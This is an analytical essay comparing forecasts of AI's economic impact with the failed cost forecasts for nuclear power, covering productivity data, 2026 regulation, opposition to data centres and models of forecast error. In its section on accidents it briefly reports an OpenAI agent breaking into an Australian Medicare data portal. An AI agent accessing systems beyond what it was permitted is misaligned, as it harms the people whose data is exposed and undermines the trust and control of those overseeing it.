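Trials of individual workers show the clearest gains. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) summarises the best-known ones. People doing professional writing tasks and customer support staff became more productive with AI, and the least skilled or experienced gained most. But these trials covered narrow tasks over short periods. A worker who spends a tenth of the week on letters and drafts them in 40% less time saves 4% of the week, and the employer gains only if that time goes into something useful.

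Studies of whole workplaces find smaller effects. Ruan cites research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who followed Danish workers through the first years of chatbots and found rapid adoption but small effects on earnings and recorded hours. American companies that invested more in AI grew faster and developed more new products, with the growth concentrated in larger companies. But companies that were already doing well may have been better able to afford the investment, so AI may not explain all of the difference.

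Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that US output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter. Quarterly figures are volatile, so this may not be an acceleration. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% over the year ending that quarter, which means the three earlier quarters averaged about 1.6%. Manufacturing productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter.

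A rise of 2.1% is close to the average since the Second World War and about half a point above the average between 2007 and 2019. It rules out a large effect from AI so far, but it does not settle the argument between Acemoglu and his critics. An extra 0.07 points a year would be too small to detect in these figures. The half point is compatible with Aghion and Bunel's 0.7, but it could have many other causes, and the official release named no cause.

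National output is a worse guide than productivity because it counts companies' spending on AI whether or not the AI proves useful. American spending on information-processing equipment was about $0.5 trillion in 2024, in an economy of $29 trillion. If companies raised that by half in one year, the extra spending would equal 0.9% of output. Imported chips do not count as American output, so the measured boost would be smaller, but growth could still rise noticeably before AI saved customers any time. American utilities spent billions on reactors they later cancelled, and that spending also added to national output.

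Output per hour has this problem too, since it also rises when each worker has more equipment. Total factor productivity subtracts the contribution of equipment, so it comes closer to measuring what the technology itself adds, but it can still mislead in the early years. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues describe a "productivity J-curve", in which companies first spend heavily on retraining and reorganising. Statisticians mostly record this spending as a cost, so productivity looks worse than it is until the benefits arrive.

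The strongest evidence for large effects comes from AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, unlike a year earlier. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone speeds up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. That estimate was the main reason they brought their forecast forward. It covers one company and has a wide range. They also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

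A 1.7-fold speedup is a large effect for any technology to have on research, and it is also what we would expect if there are bottlenecks. It means that AI cuts the time needed for a given amount of progress by about 40%, even though it writes most of the code. Researchers presumably spend the remaining time waiting for experiments to run, deciding which ones to try and sharing a limited supply of chips. If the speedup keeps growing as AI takes over those tasks too, the simulations that end in an explosion will look much more plausible, and the evidence would appear in the laboratories well before the productivity statistics.

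## Regulation and public opposition in AI forecasts

The US government's computer model of reactor costs had no input for changes in safety rules, and most forecasts of AI's economic effect leave out regulation entirely.

| Forecast | Treatment of regulation |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | No term for it; companies use AI wherever it saves enough money |
| Davidson and colleagues | No term for it; the share of research that AI does is an assumption |
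| Jones and Tonetti | Constant in effect, because they measured the speed of automation under past rules |
| Korinek and colleagues | No separate term, though a lower adoption rate could stand for stricter rules |
| AI Futures Project | The latest dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development |

A paper about what AI could do can reasonably leave out regulation, but then it doesn't forecast what will happen. *AI 2027* is a partial exception because its story includes politics. In one of its two endings, the United States and China set up special economic zones where companies can build robot factories without the usual permits, so that ending forecasts looser rules, at least in those zones.

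### Two models that can include rules

*GATE* (2025), an online growth model from Epoch AI, assumes that a single planner divides the world's output, computers and workers to make people as well off as possible, with no delays for permits. Users can add a cap on the largest training runs or a tax on chips and see how much later automation arrives. They can't reserve certain work for qualified lawyers or judges, though the paper lists such rules as a possible addition.

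That omission could matter a great deal. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out what happens if AI supplies unlimited amounts of every task except a share f, and all workers move to the tasks that remain. With σ again measuring how easily one task can replace another,

new output ÷ old output = f^(−1/(1−σ))

The formula doesn't depend on why people keep those tasks. Machines may be unable to do them, or the law may forbid it.

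| Share of tasks that people keep | Output if σ = 0.2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 times | 100 times |
| 20% | 7.5 times | 25 times |
| 50% | 2.4 times | 4 times |

If machines can do 90% of tasks but the law reserves some of these for people, leaving machines with 80%, the gain at σ = 0.5 falls from 100-fold to 25-fold. A 25-fold gain would still allow about 12 years of growth at 30% a year, so reserving a few professions would not keep growth ordinary. For that, the law would have to reserve something like half of all tasks, or the change would have to take many decades. The gains in the table are also too large for the near term, since Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

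In *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) estimated how much actual regulations could reduce the gains from AI. They applied Acemoglu's method to 31 European countries and got a productivity gain of about 1.1% over five years. They then assumed that rules halve AI's usefulness wherever they apply. Laws that require licences or training for certain jobs cut the gain by around 15%, the EU's AI Act by another 15%, and privacy laws by 10%. Together they cut it by well over 30%, to roughly 0.7%.

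The halving is illustrative, because nobody knows how much these rules discourage the use of AI. In this method the gain is proportional to the amount of work AI can help with, so if halving the work that at least one of the rules affects removes a third of the gain, that work must account for about two thirds of the gain. This share doesn't depend on the choice of a half. The licensing laws are also much older than today's AI, so a forecaster who watches only new AI laws would miss them.

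In Britain, too, lawmakers wrote few existing regulations with AI in mind, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy. The study also reports that the government directs about 45% of spending in the economy, so purchasing decisions by hospitals and ministries could matter as much as the law.

Even the IMF paper only estimates what a given set of rules would cost, as United Engineers did for reactors. It doesn't predict how the rules will change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends building separate models of the barriers to adoption in each sector. It also recommends involving more economists, because computer scientists currently dominate AI forecasting.

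### From nuclear energy to nuclear weapons

Erdil and Besiroglu also discuss whether regulation could keep growth below 30% a year. Governments could restrict large training runs, require human supervision of AI in courtrooms and hospitals, or use copyright law to deny developers training data. They consider it "unlikely" that such measures will block explosive growth. But they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and they list the strength of regulation among the main uncertainties.

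Their case rests partly on enforcement. Better software keeps reducing the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. For image recognition, the estimates they cite have that requirement halving every 9 to 16 months. If a rule limits developers to a fraction of the computing they would otherwise use, a rough estimate of the delay is

delay = halving time × log₂(computing without the rule ÷ computing under the rule)

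A rule that halves the available computing power delays a given AI ability by 9 to 16 months, and one that removes 99% of it causes a delay of 5 to 9 years. The real delay would probably be longer, because researchers also need computers to find better software. A government could lower the limit on computing power every year to keep up with better software, but it would then have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, which Erdil and Besiroglu think would eventually require extreme surveillance.

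Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster, once put more weight on regulation. He argued that transformative AI would come later than most forecasters thought, partly because governments would slow it as they had slowed nuclear energy. He had imagined a delay of 20 years, but in *Updating my AI timelines*, written in late 2022, he reduced this to between 3 and 10 years. He still thought other people underrated the argument.

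Barnett's median for the first year of 30% growth, or something equally significant, was around 2047. He would lean towards a date before 2039 if there were no coordinated delays or unrelated catastrophes, and if forecasters like him weren't fundamentally mistaken. Regulation accounts for only part of that gap, but publishing both dates let readers see how much the forecast depended on those conditions. A utility could have done the same by giving one cost for a reactor under current rules and another under the rules it expected by the time the reactor opened.

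By October 2025 Barnett had changed his comparison. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that nuclear energy was easy to restrain because coal, gas and dams do the same job at a similar price. They think nuclear weapons are the better precedent, because nothing else can do what those weapons do and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Erdil and Besiroglu had made the same comparison in 2023.

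The three men founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. As promoters, they benefit from the argument that nobody can stop their product. They also concede that regulation can cause delay, and delay can make a dated forecast wrong. The Atomic Energy Commission's forecast for 2000 would still have been wrong if the United States had reached 1,200 gigawatts in 2060.

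### What governments did in 2026

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Congress had passed no new law, so a forecaster following only legislation would have missed these restrictions.

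The European Union mostly loosened its AI rules. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for others. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of people, effective 2 December 2026.

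In September, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (September 2026). These restrictions will barely affect productivity figures soon, but they show that public bodies can refuse a technology that is cheap and already popular.

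The most drastic proposals have not succeeded so far. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. In November, Casar made a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices.

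Nearly all the changes to reactor rules in the 1970s raised costs, but the 2026 record on AI regulation is more mixed. That mixed record is a good reason to widen the range of a growth forecast, and a weaker reason to lower its central estimate. The range should widen more on the slow side, because Europe's loosening of its AI rules only postponed duties, while the bill in Congress would stop the most advanced AI work altogether.

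### Opposition to data centres

AI Impacts traces the American movement against nuclear power to local campaigns, such as the one that stopped the plant at Bodega Bay in the early 1960s. Campaigners built on those successes to create national organisations. They delayed individual plants without ever winning a national ban.

Opposition to data centres has also begun locally. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, estimated in 2025 that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion over two years. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, with a design that needs much less water.

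These residents were mostly worried about their bills and their wells, and many would have objected to any factory that used as much water. A forecaster who follows only the safety debate could miss this kind of opposition, just as one could have missed the Calvert Cliffs ruling on reactors.

Still, a blocked data centre is easier to replace than a blocked reactor. An AI user in Tucson can be served from another state, and many developers negotiate with several places at once. Local opposition would greatly reduce the total amount of computing only if it spread to most suitable places or combined with the existing shortage of grid connections. Until then, it mainly makes local forecasts unreliable, including those of the utilities that plan to supply the data centres.

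### Reactor licences and AI rules

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several differences between the two technologies come up repeatedly: AI is software, it changes very fast, private companies lead its development, and governments don't agree on its dangers as they did on those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. The works are mostly about how to make AI safe, but the same differences also affect how wrong a change in regulation can make a forecast.

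Construction time is the most important of them. If costs rise by 14% a year, as they did for reactors in the 1970s, a builder who assumes fixed rules will be wrong by

actual cost ÷ forecast cost = 1.14^(years of construction)

Even if AI rules tightened as fast as reactor rules did, a data centre that takes two years to build would cost only about 30% more than forecast, and the AI company could correct its forecast for the next one. At the same rate, a reactor that takes eleven years to build would cost 4.2 times its forecast.

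AI models are even easier to change. Engineers can revise a model and send the new version to every customer, whereas new fire rules after Browns Ferry required builders to reroute cables in every unfinished plant. AI companies also replace their leading models within months, so they can design the next one to comply with new rules.

But short product lives make delays before release more expensive. If a leading model's share of revenue halves every twelve weeks, as it roughly does on OpenRouter, and a review holds up its release by 30 days while rivals go ahead, the developer loses

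1 − 2^(−30/84) = 22%

of the revenue the model would have earned in a market of constant size. A month's delay to a reactor that will run for 40 years costs far less in proportion. The loss shrinks if every developer faces the same review, because rivals' new models then arrive later too. The June withdrawal applied only to Anthropic.

In work that already needs a licence, the process of introducing AI looks more like that for nuclear power. A hospital can't try out a new diagnostic system as freely as a programmer tries a new coding tool, and a court may insist that a qualified person sign a document. Under some proposals in Hatz's review, developers of the most advanced models would also have to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level, as reactor owners do.

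*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) uses a mathematical model to find the best rule for regulating a technology that society can't easily undo. Regulators in the model learn about the technology's dangers by watching people use it and also simply by waiting. The best rule is a cap on how far developers may scale up in each period, which regulators can raise or leave unchanged as they learn more, but never lower. The paper is about what governments should do, and few governments follow economists' models closely. But a government that did would change its rules deliberately, and a forecaster who assumed this year's cap would last would expect too little growth, whereas utilities that assumed fixed rules for nuclear power expected too much.

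### Could an accident do what Three Mile Island did?

Three Mile Island is a weak precedent because the American nuclear industry was already in trouble by 1979. Other accidents had clearer effects. According to AI Impacts, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany decided to close all its reactors in 2011 after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, although the Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation. France kept its reactors after both accidents. Even a forecaster who knew when the accidents would happen would have needed to know each country's politics to predict their effects.

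Governments have already reacted to small AI accidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government only learned of it in September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (see *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). A serious accident, such as one that killed people or shut down hospitals or banks for a long time, would presumably provoke a much stronger response. Erdil and Besiroglu also think large, visible failures could frighten people into action.

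The regulatory response to AI could be quicker than it was for reactors, and easier to reverse. The Commerce Department's order took two AI models off the market and they were back within three weeks, while owners of half-built reactors spent years on the changes that followed the Three Mile Island accident.

How long a restriction lasts may depend on how much it costs. A study cited by AI Impacts estimates that closing about half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and that air pollution from the replacement plants killed 1,100 people a year. The money is less than 0.1% of Germany's national income, which may be why voters accepted the closures, though that makes it harder to explain why they accepted the deaths. If Acemoglu is right that the gains from AI will be small, giving it up would cost a country little more than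 this at first, but far more once AI did much of the country's work. An accident would therefore probably restrict AI most if it happened soon, while people could still easily do without it.

### The argument from competition

Barnett and colleagues expect that any country that restricts AI will fall behind, and that governments will therefore drop their restrictions. They point out that Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century and that smugglers took the designs abroad anyway. Erdil and Besiroglu add that Britain forbade skilled workers to emigrate, and had repealed both bans by the 1840s.

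The argument from competition between countries is stronger the larger the gains from AI are. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 2%, the first will be 3.4 times as large after five years, which would be hard for governments to ignore. If AI adds only half a percentage point to annual growth, the gap after five years is about 2.5%, and voters might well accept that in return for stricter rules. Competition therefore can't be used to defend a forecast of explosive growth against doubts that the growth will start. Governments would feel the pressure only after some country had begun to pull ahead, and rules could prevent any country from getting that far.

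*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that even small savings can lead companies to adopt AI, because a company may be unable to give up a saving its competitors have, provided it covers the cost of adoption. But competitors in the same country usually face the same rules, so the argument better explains why companies adopt what the law allows than why governments would relax the law. The paper also reports that Acemoglu, in an October 2026 interview, said AI agents had arrived faster than he expected but companies were still slow to use them in production.

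*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, which has the same author as the AI Impacts study, questions whether a country with lax rules would get ahead. Innovation needs capital, educated people, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, and countries that flout international rules rarely offer all of these. Copying a technology is much easier than inventing it, so rules that stop the first inventor work better than rules that try to stop its spread. That would favour restrictions on the few countries that lead in AI, and it would make their timing important. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago also rejects the claim that the path of technology is fixed. He co-founded an AI company too, so founders with similar interests can disagree about this.

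In June 2026, the United States used export controls, which usually keep technology from rivals, against one of its own leading companies, and American customers lost access too. This complicates Erdil and Besiroglu's expectation that concern about national security would weaken attempts to slow AI down. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", though he gave no details. Rivalry between states can speed AI up, but it also gives governments a reason to control who may use the best models and when.

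## Which nuclear errors AI forecasts repeat

AI forecasts clearly repeat one of the five main errors behind the nuclear forecasts and partly repeat three others.

| Nuclear error | With AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters were the main source | Partly | Only AI companies know their own costs, but outsiders make their own forecasts of prices, capability and growth |
| Buyers took a price for a cost | Partly | OpenAI spends about twice what it earns, but rival hosts of open-weight models have cut prices almost as fast |
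| Forecasters assumed that experience would cut costs | Not | Researchers have measured several years of falling prices |
| Forecasters assumed that rules would stay the same | Repeated | Most growth forecasts leave regulation out |
| Forecasters extended past demand | Partly | Utilities are planning for data centres that may never open, but forecasters have also underestimated AI sales |

The contrast with nuclear power applies only to the price of using a model. Forecasts of 30% growth a year also assume that robots will build factories cheaply, much as American forecasters in the mid-1950s assumed that later reactors would cost half as much as those still under construction.

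Forecasters could more easily avoid confusing price with cost if AI companies reported the cost of running their models separately from the cost of developing new ones.

### How typical is nuclear power?

People still study the nuclear forecasts because they failed so badly, so they are a biased comparison. Solar power started at about the same time and did far better. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the price of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars.

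Official forecasters failed to predict much of solar power's success. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler compared the Energy Information Administration's yearly forecasts since 2008 with what happened, and called those for solar and wind power before 2015 "really bad". In 2008 the agency also expected coal power to keep growing. Coal power began to decline immediately, but the agency did not forecast a long-term decline until 2023. The agency made these large errors even though it was independent and had no commercial interest in coal or solar power.

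Solar power isn't typical either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on predictions that 169 experts and superforecasters made in 2022. For 2024, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by a factor of at least 30.

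Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when two technologies differ greatly, because we learn something by working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Similarly, forecasters can use the nuclear record to find possible errors, but they need a much larger sample of technologies to estimate how likely those errors are.

### Forecast errors across 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. In their model, a technology's cost changes each year by its usual percentage plus a random shock, and the effect of each shock is permanent. If a shortage raises the cost by 10% this year, the expected cost in every later year is 10% higher than it would have been without the shortage.

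To test this, they put themselves at many dates in the past and used only the previous five yearly changes in cost to forecast up to 20 years ahead. That gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. According to the simplest version of their model, the average squared error should be

average squared error = K² × (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, m is the number of past yearly changes it uses, and K is the usual size of a year's shock. Errors are in logarithms, so a cost of twice the forecast counts the same as a cost of half the forecast. The first τ in the last bracket comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend, an error that grows with every year ahead and shrinks with a longer record.

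The actual squared errors were about twice as large, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A fuller version of the formula allows for this. For a technology whose cost varies as much as that of solar panels (K = 0.15), it gives roughly these typical errors, in either direction:

| Years ahead | With 5 past yearly changes | With 33 past yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
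| 5 | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 4.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 20 | 16 times | 3.3 times |

An American utility that started a reactor in 1968 was forecasting about eight years ahead from roughly five years of prices. The typical error at that distance is a factor of about 3.5, so the utilities' average error of a factor of three was not unusually large. But nearly all their forecasts were too low. Farmer and Lafond note that American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. If the errors had come only from random shocks, about half of the forecasts would have been too high. The forecasters left out something that kept raising costs, such as tighter safety rules.

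The study dropped nuclear power, along with 12 other technologies, because its cost had risen. A forecaster in 1968 could not have known to drop it, so these error ranges are too optimistic for a technology that has not yet been shown to get cheaper. Still, only two of the 66 technologies became more expensive on average. Crude oil rose very slightly and nuclear electricity rose much more. That suggests nuclear power's record is rare. However, the researchers chose technologies mainly by what data they could find, and people may keep better records of products that succeed.

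Farmer and Lafond also used the method to forecast the price of solar panels. Their central estimate for 2030 is about $0.15 per watt, with a 95% range from $0.02 to $1.13. They put the chance that the 2030 price will be above the 2013 level at about 5%. Extending the growth trend in solar use was less successful. It suggested that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, but in 2024 it supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seems to depart from its trend more than cost does. Nuclear forecasts were also further off on capacity than on cost.

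### Small products and large projects

Solar panels are much smaller than reactors, and their cost has fallen more with each doubling of production. *Nuclear fusion for AI* (Araiinejad and Nair, 2026) cites average cost reductions per doubling, or learning rates, of 23% for solar panels, 20% for lithium-ion batteries, 12% for onshore wind and 2% for nuclear fission. After ten doublings, cost falls to 7% of its original level at a 23% learning rate, but only to 82% at a 2% rate. Other studies report a negative rate for fission, so 2% may be too high.

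A gigawatt of capacity takes about 2.5 million 400-watt solar panels or one large reactor. A panel maker can try a change on one production line, measure the result within weeks and drop it if it fails. A reactor builder may wait ten years to learn whether a change saved money, and by then many of the workers have left. Panels are also nearly identical, whereas each reactor has to fit its site, its local contractors and the rules in force at the time.

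Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects go over budget, finds a similar pattern in cost overruns. Solar farms, built from many identical parts, tend to stay close to budget, while nuclear plants have some of the largest overruns. Size may not explain all of the difference. Products also sell more when they get cheaper, so a fall in price with another cause can look like the result of learning from production.

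Chips clearly belong with solar panels. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year and the cost of computer memory by about 36%. AI models are harder to classify. Training a leading model is a large, expensive project, but copying the finished model costs almost nothing, and its developer starts on the next one within months. AI developers therefore learn from their mistakes almost as quickly as panel makers do, though each mistake costs much more.

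Data centres fall in between. Builders can repeat the same hall and fill it with factory-made equipment, but each site needs its own permits and grid connection. The largest ones are closer to reactors. Araiinejad and Nair cite a reported plan for OpenAI's Stargate project that would cost $100 billion, need about 5 gigawatts of power and take five to six years to build. If its costs rose by 14% a year, as reactor costs did in the 1970s, it would cost about twice its forecast.

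Adopting AI can also resemble building a reactor. Each hospital that reorganises its work around AI has its own records, staff and legal duties, and it may need years to find out whether the change saved money. Forecasters are therefore more likely to make errors like those of the nuclear forecasters when predicting power supply and adoption than when predicting chip or token prices.

### Forecasts that AI would progress more slowly

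Many forecasters have underestimated AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that by 2025 AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

One surprise proves little, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But the forecasters also underestimated scores on three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 7% to 20%, while experts had given them 21% to 44%. The same improvements in language models raised all the scores, so these misses are not independent. They still show that the superforecasters, who were chosen for their record on other subjects, did no better than the experts on these AI questions.

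People who follow AI closely have made the same mistake more recently. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that began on 20 April. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

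Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also made a forecast that soon looked too low. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year models would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she reports that a model released in February had already reached about 12 hours. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, but she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

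Cotra also wrote the best-known long-range forecast of the early 2020s, which compared the computing needed to train an AI with estimates based on the human brain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she was right that larger models trained with more computing would keep improving. But her central date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, which is the number most readers remembered, no longer seems plausible. Like the forecasters who expected nuclear power to work but got its cost wrong, she understood how the technology would develop but got the date wrong.

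Some AI forecasts have been accurate, and others too optimistic. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1995 textbook that extrapolated from chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would surpass the world champion in 1997. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who predicted AI test scores about a year ahead.

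| Test | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

The forecasters did well on two tests, underestimated two and overestimated one. They were unusually bullish, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But those who expected such machines later were about as accurate on the tests. Lifland and Kokotajlo, however, graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and found them too optimistic.

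*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that several members of the AI Futures Project moved their dates for human-level AI later during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. These reversals are less worrying than the long run of upward revisions to reactor cost estimates, because a forecaster whose revisions keep going the same way could probably have made some of them sooner.

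### Capability and economic effect

A forecaster can underestimate AI's capabilities and still overestimate its economic effect, because the effect also depends on how widely people use AI and how much they gain from it. If a forecaster expects half the capability that arrives but five times the adoption, the predicted effect is 2.5 times the actual one. Nuclear forecasters made a similar pair of errors. Well-run reactors eventually produced more electricity for their size than anyone had predicted, but utilities built so few that total output was far below the forecasts.

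Test scores make this mistake more likely because they measure only capability. AI models also improve fastest at tasks a computer can check, since companies can train them on millions of attempts. Epoch AI points out that the research tasks in RE-Bench give quick, clear feedback and involve little work in parallel. A researcher at an AI company, by contrast, has to work with millions of lines of code and many unfinished experiments.

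Sales, by contrast, have exceeded forecasts. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, which explains some of the miss. But revenue also grew almost fivefold in a year, when many had expected it to double or triple.

The missing $14.4 billion equals about 0.05% of American output, so a forecaster could underestimate revenue by that much and still be far too optimistic about growth. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a test score because customers are spending their own money, but they may also be paying for experiments that fail.

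The *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, predicted faster progress in capability than occurred, but one of the people who graded it wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was ahead of its predictions. Someone's accuracy in forecasting capability is therefore a weak guide to their accuracy on sales, and an even weaker guide to their accuracy on growth.

### Better forecasts for a reactor begun in 1968

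Utilities that started reactors in 1968 and 1969 expected to pay $741 per kilowatt on average, in 2006 dollars, but paid $2,180. Most of them based the estimate on the plant's plan. A reference-class forecast starts from the results of similar projects instead. The idea came from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure for public works. The forecaster chooses a group of comparable finished projects, finds out how far each overran, and adjusts the new estimate by the same proportion.

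By 1968 almost no large reactors had been finished. The best comparison would have been San Onofre and Connecticut Yankee, the first two large turnkey plants. Later engineering estimates put their full cost about 48% above what their buyers had paid, but the manufacturers did not publish their costs. If they had, a utility could have raised its forecast from $741 to about $1,100.

| Method | Forecast per kilowatt |
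|---|---|
| The owners' own forecasts | $741 |
| Adjusted for the true cost of two turnkey plants | $1,100 |
| Range based on errors for other technologies | $210 to $2,600 |
| Actual cost | $2,180 |

The adjusted forecast is still only half the actual cost, but it might have changed many decisions. Komanoff estimated that a reactor could cost 20% to 40% more to build than a coal plant and still break even. A utility that expected the two to cost about the same to build would have found that adding 48% to the reactor's cost made coal cheaper. It could have ordered a coal plant, or waited for the first large reactors to open.

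The range in the table runs from about $210 to $2,600 per kilowatt. Its ends are $741 divided and multiplied by 3.5, the typical error for a forecast eight years ahead with five years of data. Of the three forecasts, only this one includes the actual cost. Nobody had Farmer and Lafond's figures in 1968, and no engineer would have believed the low end. But a utility that took the high end seriously would have had a strong reason to order one reactor rather than four.

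Adjusting a forecast by the overruns in a reference class of past projects can also give too low a figure if overruns are growing, as they were for nuclear plants. By 1974, utilities had results for the plants begun in 1966 and 1967, which had cost 109% more than forecast. They expected plants begun in 1974 and 1975 to cost $1,263. Adding a 109% overrun raises that to about $2,640, but the plants actually cost $4,817.

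RAND researchers later showed how to adjust early cost estimates for some of this error. They studied pioneer plants, the first commercial plants to use a new chemical or energy process, and found that early estimates were furthest below the final cost when the technology was new and engineers had completed little of the design. If reactor owners had known this in 1968, they would have had reason to finish more of the design before starting construction, or at least to distrust the estimate.

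Outsiders could also have evaluated the forecasts before any plant opened by tracking revisions to them, as Philip Sporn did for reactor prices. A similar record of the Atomic Energy Commission's capacity forecasts would have shown that the agency was raising them as reactor orders rose, though it would not have shown what the correct forecast was.

### Forecasts without a good reference class

No past technology closely matches AI that could do most human work, but a forecaster can divide the forecast into parts and find a reference class for most of them. Past construction projects can guide estimates for data centres, and records of other chips can guide forecasts of computing costs. The spread of computers and electricity gives some idea of how quickly companies might adopt AI. The forecaster then has to rely on judgement for the smaller part that remains, mainly how much AI will speed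 up research.

It can help to ask what would follow if AI reached a particular level. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot survey, asking 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how much progress would speed up, and how society would change, in several hypothetical situations. Eighteen people are too few to settle much, but answers like these help separate disagreement about whether AI will automate research from disagreement about what would happen if it did.

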